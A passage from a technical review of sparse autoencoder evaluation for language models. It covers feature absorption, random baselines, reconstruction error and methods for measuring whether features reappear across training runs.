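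Splitting takes absorption further, and reconstruction error cannot detect either one. With a large enough dictionary, "lake", "lamp" and "lion" can each have their own feature, so each token needs only one and no general feature for the letter is left. Splitting is less clearly a mistake, since the specific features may all correspond to something in the model. Absorption is worse in one respect, because it leaves a general feature with unlisted exceptions.

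It is harder to say how often training leads to absorption. In theory, absorption occurs at the exact minimum of the sparse coding objective, at least with two features. Plascencia tested this by pairing features so that the second never appeared without the first. Even when all 256 features belonged to such pairs, no SAE learned a direction that merged two of them. I don't find this very reassuring, because these SAEs also learned hardly any of the individual features, and so many features were active at once that there was perhaps little pressure to reduce that number by one. Earlier work had different results. In the paper that introduced Matryoshka SAEs, for example, standard SAEs absorbed general features in artificial data with a tree structure. Plascencia also mentions the plain L1 design and the strict numerical definition of a merge as possible reasons for the difference.

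### Random networks and random dictionaries

One response to these problems is to check whether people or other language models can make sense of the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from examples, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in passages were ones that activate the feature.

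For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Explained variance was often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input to the trained model with fresh random numbers for every token, so that the same word looked different each time. Explanations for the control scored near chance. (Loss recovered is no help in this comparison, because a model with random weights predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.)

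The likely reason is that a random network preserves some of the structure in its input. If the same word always enters as the same vector, an SAE can find a feature for that word at later layers. One feature from an untrained model, for example, was active on the word "trainers", and a feature like this is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in random models but increased at later layers in trained ones, where some features covered several different words and still fit a single explanation. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find something extra in a trained model, but say the average scores fail to show it. The scores separated trained from random models better for the smallest models, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found for a one-layer model.

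The activations of a random network do contain these features, so the SAEs were arguably not wrong here. But it would be a mistake to infer from the scores that the network had learned them.

A second kind of baseline keeps the trained language model but makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In the second, they could move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

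| Version | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test changes one attribute of a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that its other attributes, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. The version of the SAE with directions near their random start scored 0.88 on automated explanations, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

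Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this depends on choosing the best baseline separately for each score. The baseline that keeps the directions near their starting values does well at editing, while the one that leaves them completely random does better at detecting concepts. In their own significance tests, with three seeds per version and 30 comparisons across two models, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but was significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. So of these scores, reconstruction best distinguished trained SAEs from partly random ones.

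The second baseline is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore change each feature a lot, so I give more weight to the versions with a fully frozen part. Even in those versions, the other part is trained. When the directions are random and frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and the concept test uses only that information.

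The editing score has its own problem. It averages success at changing the target attribute with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline had an explained variance of zero and detected concepts only at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

The baselines provide a more useful zero point for explained variance. With 160 active features, directions drawn uniformly at random reached 0.43 on Gemma, and directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations reached 0.57. Most of an explained variance of 0.6 can therefore be achieved without learning any directions.

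### What the error contains

Early evidence suggested that SAE error is not random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024), which *Sparse but Wrong* cites, found that the error may be pathological and non-linear. If so, adding more directions to the dictionary might not remove it, and we could not assume that the features are a complete but slightly imprecise account of the activation.

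A slightly earlier paper by Engels and colleagues, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), suggests one way structured error could arise. They found that language models represent some concepts as a circle rather than along a single direction. Suppose an SAE covers such a circle with eight evenly spaced directions and can use only one at a time. The squared error is zero when the activation lies along one of these directions, and about 15% of the activation's squared length when it lies halfway between two neighboring ones. The error depends only on where the activation lies on the circle, so it contains information about the concept.

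The error can also consist of whole features that the SAE never learned. In a second experiment with artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues varied how common the features were, from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three types found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is possible because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss the rarest half and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

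Their artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model, and nobody knows how the frequencies of a language model's true features are distributed. But the bias towards common features follows from squared error, so we should expect it in real SAEs too. The bias is a particular problem for anyone looking for rare behaviour, and it means that separate runs may leave out the same features.

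### Features that match but never activate

Even if a learned direction matches a true one almost perfectly, the feature may never become active. The decoder holds the direction, but the encoder determines when the feature is active. The usual measure of recovery compares only the directions. Bal checked this for the SAEs with 4 and 13 active features in the table above. For each of the 22 true features, Bal took the nearest decoder direction and ran 500 inputs that contained only that true feature. A match is "causally inert" if the SAE feature was not active on any of these inputs, since setting it to zero would then have no effect.

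Bal's abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features are inert in the degraded SAE ($k = 13$) and 9% in the good one ($k = 4$). The 9% is 2 features out of 22. The 77% is 17 out of 22, but those 22 are all the matched pairs, including those that fell short of the 0.90 bar for recovery. Only about 11% of features passed the bar in that SAE, so most of the 17 cannot have been recovered. It is not surprising that a direction that does not closely match a feature is inactive when the feature appears.

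When Bal repeated the audit with a fully deterministic training procedure, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the degraded SAE and again 2 of 22 in the good one. I would use these figures, though they come from one seed per SAE. The degraded SAE now recovered 18 features rather than two or three, a far larger change than the earlier variation between seeds. Bal attributes the changed counts to the new procedure producing different final weights.

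All five inert features in the repeat have the same cause. The toy model stores some pairs of features along one line, in opposite directions. The SAE learns a single direction for the line, and its encoder discards negative values, so the SAE feature is active for one member of the pair and never for the other. It can still match that other member with a cosine of 0.9998, because Bal ignores the sign. If Bal counted the sign, as Korznikov and colleagues and Plascencia do in their experiments, none of these five matches would qualify as a recovery.

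"Inert" is also too strong a word for these five. Bal set the shared SAE feature to a negative value and found that the model's output for the silent member rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The direction can therefore steer the model even though it is useless for detecting the feature.

Bal also describes a second cause, in which a feature with a fairly good direction keeps falling outside the $k$ largest values. Whether one feature with a cosine of 0.92 was inert depended on which build of the same software Bal used. This second cause is closer to what most people would worry about in a real SAE, but there is little evidence for it.

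Bal then tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts defined by short sets of prompts. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even with the threshold lowered to a cosine of 0.5, and one of those features was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens, but checking whether a feature is ever active when its concept is present takes only one pass through the encoder, so there is little reason to skip it.

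### What a poor score rules out

If the directions and strengths are right and enough features are allowed to be active, the sum of the features has to be close to the activation. A large error means that at least one of these conditions fails, or that the activation is not a sum of sparse features. It does not by itself show that the directions are wrong. For example, the true dictionary reconstructed activations poorly at an L0 of 5 because it needed 11 active features.

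A poor reconstruction score may come from the features' strengths rather than from the dictionary. Bal took an SAE with an L1 penalty and about four active features, kept the same features active on each input, and recalculated only their strengths. This cut the squared error by 91% and raised the strengths by 22.5% on average, reversing the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. The same procedure cut the error of a TopK SAE by 65% with almost no change in the average strength. So before concluding that the dictionary caused a poor score, researchers can allow more active features and recalculate the strengths.

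A poor reconstruction score, whatever its cause, shows that the active features do not fully account for the activation, so a missing feature is no evidence that the concept is missing from the activation. If the model predicts text much worse when the reconstruction replaces the activation, the features leave out something that the later layers use. If an SAE scores no higher than one with random directions at the same L0 and dictionary size, its reconstruction gives no reason to think that training found better directions than chance.

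## Measuring stability by matching features between runs

Most stability scores compare only the dictionaries of separate training runs, so researchers need neither text nor the language model to compute them once the SAEs are trained. But they must train two or more SAEs, which at least doubles the training compute, and the score depends on several choices that papers do not always report.

### From separate runs to a table of similarities

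Researchers first decide what should differ between the runs: the starting weights, the order of the data or the sample of text. Gerasimov and colleagues kept a pool of about 262,000 activations in memory and drew 8,192 of them at random for each training step. They fixed the seed for these draws, so their runs differed only in the starting weights. The starting weights always have to differ, because runs that share them may agree for that reason alone.

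Everything else stays fixed, including the type of SAE, the dictionary size, the sparsity setting and the length of training.

The next step is to drop dead features. A dead feature gets little or no signal from training, so its direction may stay close to its random starting value. Suppose that 20% of features are dead and match at a similarity of 0.16, while the rest match at 0.80. Including the dead features lowers the mean to 0.67, although the other features are no less stable. Someone comparing training methods may want to count dead features against a method, but should then report how many there are and what counts as dead. To find dead features to revive during training, Gerasimov and colleagues use a window of 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. This rule would usually classify a feature that is active once in a million tokens as dead.

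Researchers then scale every decoder direction to length one, so the cosine similarity of two features is the dot product of their directions. They compute this for every feature $i$ in run A and every feature $j$ in run B, which gives a table with entries $S_{ij} = d_i^A \cdot d_j^B$. For two dictionaries of 65,536 features each, the table has 4.3 billion entries.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

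The simplest way to match features is to take each feature in run A and find the most similar one in run B. The average of these similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{F_A} \sum_{i=1}^{F_A} \max_j S_{ij},$$

where $F_A$ is the number of features in run A. Sharkey and colleagues introduced this score in 2022, in Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. (Conjecture is an AI safety company.) They first used it on artificial data, to measure how close the SAE had come to each true feature. For a small language model, where they did not know the true features, they compared dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so agreement between two dictionaries suggests that both are right. Averaging over the smaller dictionary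 let them ignore surplus features in the larger one, which they expected to be dead or duplicates.

Here is an example with three features in each run:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The nearest neighbours of A1, A2 and A3 are B1, B1 and B3. The mean is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.72, and two of the three features have a match above 0.7. But A1 and A2 both match B1, which can happen if run A uses two features for something that run B covers with one.

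If we start from run B instead, the best similarities are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.63, and only one feature has a match above 0.7. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* notes this asymmetry when comparing two GPT-2 dictionaries, where one direction gives 768 similarities and the other gives 1,536.

One-to-one matching removes the asymmetry by giving every feature a different partner and choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, the best of the six possible pairings matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Its total is 1.90, so the mean similarity is 0.63, and one of the three matches is above 0.7. The next-best pairing matches A2 with B1 and totals 1.30.

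With 20 features in each run, there are more than two quintillion possible pairings, too many to try. The Hungarian algorithm instead gives each feature in both runs a number, such that the two numbers for any pair add up to at least that pair's similarity. The total similarity of any pairing therefore can't exceed the sum of all the numbers. The algorithm adjusts the numbers and the pairing until these two totals are equal, which proves that the pairing is the best. In the example, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.10 for run A and 0.40, 0.15 and 0.30 for run B satisfy the condition for every pair, and they add up to 1.90.

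The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the mean similarity after one-to-one matching, ignoring sign. In the definition of Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their position paper, it amounts to

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{F} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lvert S_{i\,\pi(i)} \rvert,$$

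where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the $F$ features. With more than two runs, they average over all pairs of runs, and in their experience two or three runs are enough for a steady estimate. The pairs are not independent, though. Five runs give ten scores, but each run enters four of them, so one unusual run can lower four scores at once. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats the scores as dependent for this reason. An error bar that treats them as ten separate measurements will probably be too narrow.

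Song and colleagues take the absolute value of the cosine similarity because they ignore differences in scale, including multiplication by a negative number. This is too lenient for most SAEs, since a direction and its opposite are active on different tokens. Suppose run A has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and run B has the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction in run B is exactly opposite to one in run A, so PW-MCC is 1. If the sign is kept, every best match has a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Paulo and Belrose keep the sign, as do Gerasimov and colleagues.

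One-to-one matching is also slow. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features, so a dictionary four times as large takes about 64 times as long, compared with 16 times for nearest-neighbour matching. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match 65,536 features.

The choice between the two matching methods often makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that the great majority of features had the same similarity under both methods, and the share they counted as common to two runs hardly changed. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest neighbours with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8% (features in both sets, divided by features in either). Nearest neighbours are therefore a reasonable choice for runs of the same size and design. The choice probably matters more when one dictionary is much larger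 than the other or contains many near-duplicates, as in the 3-by-3 example.

### Counting the features that two runs share

A mean similarity of 0.80 could come from a dictionary in which every feature matches at 0.80, or from one in which 70% match at 0.95 and 30% at 0.45. In the second dictionary, most features are reproducible but a large minority are not, which a user would want to know before labelling any of them. Paulo and Belrose found that real similarities tend to form two clusters, one high and one low. Song and colleagues also warn that the mean can hide unstable features among the rarer ones, and they report how much features of each activation frequency contribute to the mean.

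The mean also depends on which features it covers. In one experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data with 80 true ones. The mean similarity to the true features was 0.95, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. The first mean covers 80 learned features, one per true feature, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. PW-MCC would be 0.77 if, for example, half of the learned features matched between runs at 0.95 and the other half at 0.59. So PW-MCC can be low even when the SAEs recover the true features well, if the dictionary has many spare features.

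The usual alternative to a mean is to count matches above a threshold, most often a cosine of 0.7. This is a fairly loose standard, because two directions with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart, and only about half of the squared length of one lies along the other. Even if a feature in run A matches one in run B at 0.7, and that one matches a feature in run C at 0.7, the features in A and C can be roughly perpendicular.

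Some evidence suggests that a threshold of 0.7 is in a sensible range. Song and colleagues paired features from two SAEs, had a language model explain each feature, and asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for the least similar pairs, 4.1 for pairs with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58. They rated only 20 pairs in each group, and the top group is too broad to show whether 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 is the best threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable features always fell, but the types of SAE they compared stayed in the same order. Comparisons within a paper are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

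Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that includes the encoder. Training starts with a feature's encoder and decoder directions equal, but they can drift apart. Paulo and Belrose therefore run one-to-one matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions $g_i$, also scaled to length one. Feature $i$ in run A is shared with feature $j$ in run B if

$$\pi_{dec}(i) = \pi_{enc}(i) = j, \qquad d_i^A \cdot d_j^B \ge 0.7, \qquad g_i^A \cdot g_j^B \ge 0.7.$$

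In the 3-by-3 example, A1 and B1 pass the decoder test, but they would not count as shared if their encoder directions had a cosine of 0.65 or if the encoder matching paired A1 with B2. When the two matchings disagree, both cosines are usually low, so requiring the matchings to agree probably excludes few pairs that would otherwise pass. But percentages under this rule are not directly comparable with those from papers that use only the decoder.

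### Reappearance over many runs

Two runs show whether a feature came back once. To estimate how likely it is to come back, researchers need many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues take one run as the anchor and look for each of its features in $N$ others:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{ \max_j\; d_i^{(0)} \cdot d_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7 \right\}.$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is a direction in the anchor run, $d_j^{(k)}$ is a direction in run $k$, and the term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ contains a close match for $d_i^{(0)}$ and 0 otherwise. So $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of runs with a match. The paper calls a feature stable if this share is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The mean of $\hat{p}_i$ over all anchor features is the share of anchor features that have a match in another run, averaged over those runs.

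In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, which gives 95 comparisons for each feature. With far fewer runs, the method would put more features in the wrong category. A feature with a true probability of 0.90 falls below the 0.95 threshold for stability, but with only eight comparisons, it has a 43% chance of appearing in all of them. With 95 comparisons, its chance of reaching the threshold is about 3%. The method assigns probabilities only to features that the anchor run learned, so the researchers repeat it with several anchors.

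Paulo and Belrose summarized nine runs differently, by counting the features in one run that had no counterpart in any of the others. They did this for every subset of the nine and every choice of base run. If the reappearance probabilities are $p_i$, the expected share of such features is

$$\frac{1}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} (1 - p_i)^N.$$

As $N$ grows, every feature with a positive probability eventually drops out of this count. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted their counts better than one falling to zero, which suggests that some features never reappear. But a feature with a probability of 0.02 has an 85% chance of having no match in eight other runs, so nine runs are too few to distinguish features that never reappear from those that rarely do.

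### What unrelated dictionaries would score

Two dictionaries with nothing in common still have a mean maximum cosine similarity above zero, because each feature gets the best of many possible partners. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large, it roughly follows a normal distribution, so the chance that it exceeds $t$ is at most about $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ random directions, the expected number with a cosine above $t$ is then at most about $F e^{-dt^2/2}$. This falls to one at

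$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}.$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, as in many SAEs for GPT-2, this is $\sqrt{19.4 / 768}$, or about 0.16.

The formula slightly overstates the average, which is closer to 0.14. An exact calculation starts from the probability $G(t)$ that a single cosine is below $t$. The best of $F$ independent cosines is below $t$ with probability $G(t)^F$, as *Research Update: Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Bimodal* explains. Liu derives the chance level in a similar way in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* and reports predictions within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

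PW-MCC has a slightly different chance level. Ignoring the sign gives each feature twice as many chances of a high similarity, but one-to-one matching prevents two features from being matched to the same partner. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* therefore computes a separate baseline for each score. The easiest way is to generate two random dictionaries of the right size and run the same code on them.

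The number of dimensions affects the estimate much more than the number of features does. Going from 16,384 to 131,072 features in 768 dimensions raises it only from 0.16 to 0.18. In 8 dimensions, the nearest of just 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of almost 0.7. Matching features in toy models of this size therefore requires a much higher threshold or a comparison with chance.

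Liu reports scores as multiples of the chance level, which makes them hard to compare between models with different numbers of dimensions. A small model with 128 dimensions scores 0.73, or 2.44 times chance, so chance is about 0.30 and no score can exceed 3.3 times chance. Pythia 410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, scores 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. Chance should be around 0.12 there, so its similarity scores are only about 0.5, lower than the small model's despite the higher multiples. The formula $(s - c)/(1 - c)$, where $s$ is the score and $c$ is the chance level, avoids this problem because it is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement in any number of dimensions.

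The calculation also assumes that directions are spread evenly, but the directions in a trained dictionary may not be. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so two SAEs could concentrate their features in the same part of the space without having any feature in common. Let $M$ be the average of $d_i d_i^\top$ over a dictionary. If two dictionaries have the same $M$ but are otherwise unrelated, the average squared cosine between their features is $\mathrm{tr}(M^2)$ instead of $1/d$. Chance similarity is then roughly what it would be in a space of $1/\mathrm{tr}(M^2)$ dimensions, which is fewer than $d$ unless the directions are evenly spread. A component common to all features, such as one due to uncentred activations, lowers this number further.

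Gerasimov and colleagues measured a similar quantity, the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. For the unstable features in their GPT-2 dictionaries, it was 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions. Using 62% of $d$ in the formula raises the chance level from 0.16 to 0.20. This is still far below the 0.7 threshold for a match, so the choice of baseline matters for mean similarities but hardly at all for counts of matches.

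For one small model, *Research Update* compared a dictionary of 1,024 features with one of 8,192, both in 128 dimensions. Among features whose best match had a similarity below 0.5, the similarities followed almost the same distribution as those of random dictionaries, with a peak near 0.3. *Research Update* suggests that one possible reason is dead features, which may never have moved far from their random starting directions. The result is therefore only weak evidence about unrelated features that are in use.

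A more demanding baseline uses random directions with the same covariance as the trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues went further and trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable features in these SAEs collapsed, while SAEs for the trained model still had a large group of stable features. This makes it unlikely that the SAE architecture and training procedure alone produce the stable group.

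### Matching by activity, effect or subspace

Cosine similarity between decoder directions does not depend on when a feature is active or how later layers use it, and it compares only one pair of features at a time. Other matching methods address these limitations, but they require more computation or give less detail.

Matching by activity requires running both SAEs on the same text and comparing the strengths of their features on each token $x_t$:

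$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t f_i^A(x_t)\, f_j^B(x_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_i^A(x_t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t f_j^B(x_t)^2}}.$$

A simpler version divides the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. Suppose two runs learn the same direction for words that start with L. In run A, the feature is active on all such words with equal strength. In run B, more specific features have absorbed 80% of them. The decoder cosine is 1, but the activity similarity is only $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. Someone who used the feature as a detector would get very different results from the two runs.

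This method also works for models of different widths, whose directions cannot be compared. But it needs a lot of text for rare features. A feature active on one token in 100,000 will appear only about 100 times in ten million tokens. Very common features are also a problem because they overlap even when they are unrelated. If two unrelated features are each active on half of all tokens, both will be active on a third of the tokens where either is.

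*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that Bricken and colleagues matched features by activity, but that for similar features this measure correlates highly with decoder cosine similarity, which takes much less compute. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* found that with longer training, agreement between decoders rose, while agreement in activity and in functional tests lagged behind. Decoder cosine similarity may therefore work well for finding candidate matches but overstate how similar they are.

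To match features by effect, researchers remove each one and record how the model's output changes. If $\ell(x)$ is the list of scores that the model gives to possible next tokens when the activation is $x$, the effect of feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell\big(x - f_i(x)\, d_i\big).$$

Two features match if their effects on the model's output are similar across many tokens. This measure can differ sharply from decoder cosine because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Take the directions (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31), which have a cosine of 0.95, and suppose that the model's output is ten times as sensitive to the second component as to the first. Their effects are then proportional to (1, 0) and (0.95, 3.1), which have a cosine of 0.29. Two features can also point in quite different directions and have the same effect if later layers ignore the difference.

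Gerasimov and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 benchmark that evaluates matching methods by effects of this kind and by substitution, which means replacing a feature from one run with its match from another. These tests are closest to what people need when they steer a model or try to remove knowledge from it. But each feature requires its own pass through the later layers, and the effects of weak features may be too small to compare reliably. Song and colleagues leave functional equivalence to future work.

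Subspace matching drops the requirement that individual features agree. Suppose that run A has four perpendicular directions and run B has the following four, written in terms of those in run A:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Every cosine between the runs is 0.5 or −0.5, so no features match at the 0.7 threshold. Yet the two sets of features span the same four-dimensional space.

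To detect this, researchers can apply a singular value decomposition to a group of directions from run A, which finds the $r$ perpendicular directions that best summarize the group. With these as the columns of a matrix $U_r$, the overlap with a group of $m$ features from run B is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert U_r^\top d_j^B \rVert^2,$$

the average share of each feature's squared length that lies inside the subspace. In the example, it is 1. Gerasimov and colleagues used a measure of this type on the unstable features of their 96 SAEs. They found that the subspace from one run summarized the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own subspaces did.

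Subspace overlap has a high chance level too. A random $r$-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a share $r/d$ of a direction's squared length. Since the unstable features in GPT-2 effectively use about 60% of the dimensions, a random subspace of that size would score about 0.6. Comparing against the subspace of the stable features would also help test whether the overlap is specific to the unstable ones. Even a perfect overlap does not identify which feature in run B corresponds to a given feature in run A, so people could not carry their labels over from one run to the other.

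## How stable the features of language models are

Published figures for language models range from 30% of features shared between two runs to 81% found again in nearly every run. Some of this spread comes from real differences between SAEs, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers count.

### The main measurements

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M (the MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately). They used 8 billion tokens from the model's training text. Two runs shared 42% of their features when both the encoder and decoder directions had to match. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

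Together, these two numbers show that some features are much more likely to reappear than others. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the other runs, only about 1% of features (0.58⁸) would have no match in any of eight other runs.

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. They got 0.82 on Pythia 160M, from three runs with 16,384 features and 500 million tokens, and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, from two runs with 65,536 features. They used the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, rather than the output of an MLP. They tried several sparsity settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so these are best results rather than typical ones.

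Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens for each. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active on each token. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (present in at least 95% of runs), about 10% were unstable (present in at most 5%), and the other 38% were in between.

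*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used three runs for each setting and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. On Pythia 70M, with 8,192 features and 64 active per token, 64% of features were stable. At the same sparsity, 67% were stable on Pythia 160M and, after half as much training, 56% on Pythia 410M and 57% on GPT-2.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

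| Study | SAEs | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output, 32,768 features, 8 billion tokens | Share matched in one other run, by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream, 16,384 features, 0.5 billion tokens | Mean decoder similarity, ignoring sign | 0.82 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 features, 1 billion tokens | Share matched in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
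| *Neighbor Crowding* | Pythia 70M, residual stream, 8,192 features, 1 billion tokens | Share matched in both of two other runs | 64% |

The counting rule alone can change the measured stability substantially. In the GPT-2 experiment, an average of 75% of features had a match in any one other run. If feature $i$ has reappearance probability $p_i$, the share of features with a match in both of two other runs is the average of $p_i^2$. When the $p_i$ average 0.75, that share must lie between 0.75² ≈ 0.56 and 0.75. So the same SAEs would be 52% stable by the rule that Gerasimov and colleagues used and 56–75% stable by the rule in *Neighbor Crowding*.

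The 75% figure for GPT-2 is therefore the one to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, since both are shares of features matched in a single other run. The gap of 33 percentage points could come from the extra test on the encoder, the larger dictionary, the MLP or the model. Figures can differ even between write-ups of the same work. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reports in a blog post that two TopK runs shared about 53% of their features.

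The PW-MCC of 0.82 is a mean similarity, so it does not imply that 82% of features are stable. Song and colleagues report that 83% of about 16,400 matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% would pass the usual threshold of 0.7. This upper limit is not far from the 75% on GPT-2. The two features in each of the other 17% of pairs are hard to treat as the same, because their explanations were not very similar.

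Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to decompose the activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses. Song and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, replying that the right design can make features highly consistent. Their results are compatible with both claims, because most features in their best SAE reappear but a substantial minority do not.

Most of these experiments also used the same data in the same order for every run. *Neighbor Crowding* notes that this likely makes runs easier to match, and does not settle whether the features would still be stable if the order differed.

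Small differences between papers in the share of stable features mean little. Gerasimov and colleagues report 52% in one comparison and 45% in another, for TopK SAEs of the same size on the same layer of GPT-2.

### TopK against L1

Researchers disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more or less stable than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. The middle columns of the following table give the PW-MCC values from Song and colleagues, and the last column gives the stable and unstable shares from Gerasimov and colleagues.

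| SAE type | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2: stable / unstable (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% / 9.8% (64) |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% / 9.7% (64) |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 | not tested |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% / 3.4% (58) |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% / 0.3% (62) |

TopK comes first in both of the middle columns and ties for last in the final one, while ReLU does the reverse.

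Paulo and Belrose's results agree with the last column of the table. On GPT-2, they found that ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. They also cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which ReLU runs shared more than 90% of their features. That work includes a study by Braun and colleagues, who described their runs as robust to the seed. They compared only two seeds, though, and changing the seed changed the sample of text as well as the starting weights.

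The disagreement is easy to miss because the preprint by Song and colleagues attributes the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B to standard SAEs, although Paulo and Belrose measured it on TopK SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose point out that training an SAE has many local optima, so different runs can settle in different ones. TopK may make this worse because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in a feature's strength can push it out of the top $k$ and set it to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable, and suggest that the main cause of instability is fixing the number of active features, whether per token or per batch. They think an L1 penalty helps by ruling out some of the solutions that are otherwise about equally good. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, also does better than plain TopK, with 72% of features stable.

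Song and colleagues argue the opposite from theory. Proofs that a dictionary is unique usually assume that each data point uses at most $k$ features, and TopK enforces this limit. In their artificial data with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for ReLU. Unrelated directions would have an average similarity of about 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the ReLU SAE had learned almost nothing. But TopK had the advantage of being given the correct $k$, which nobody knows for a language model.

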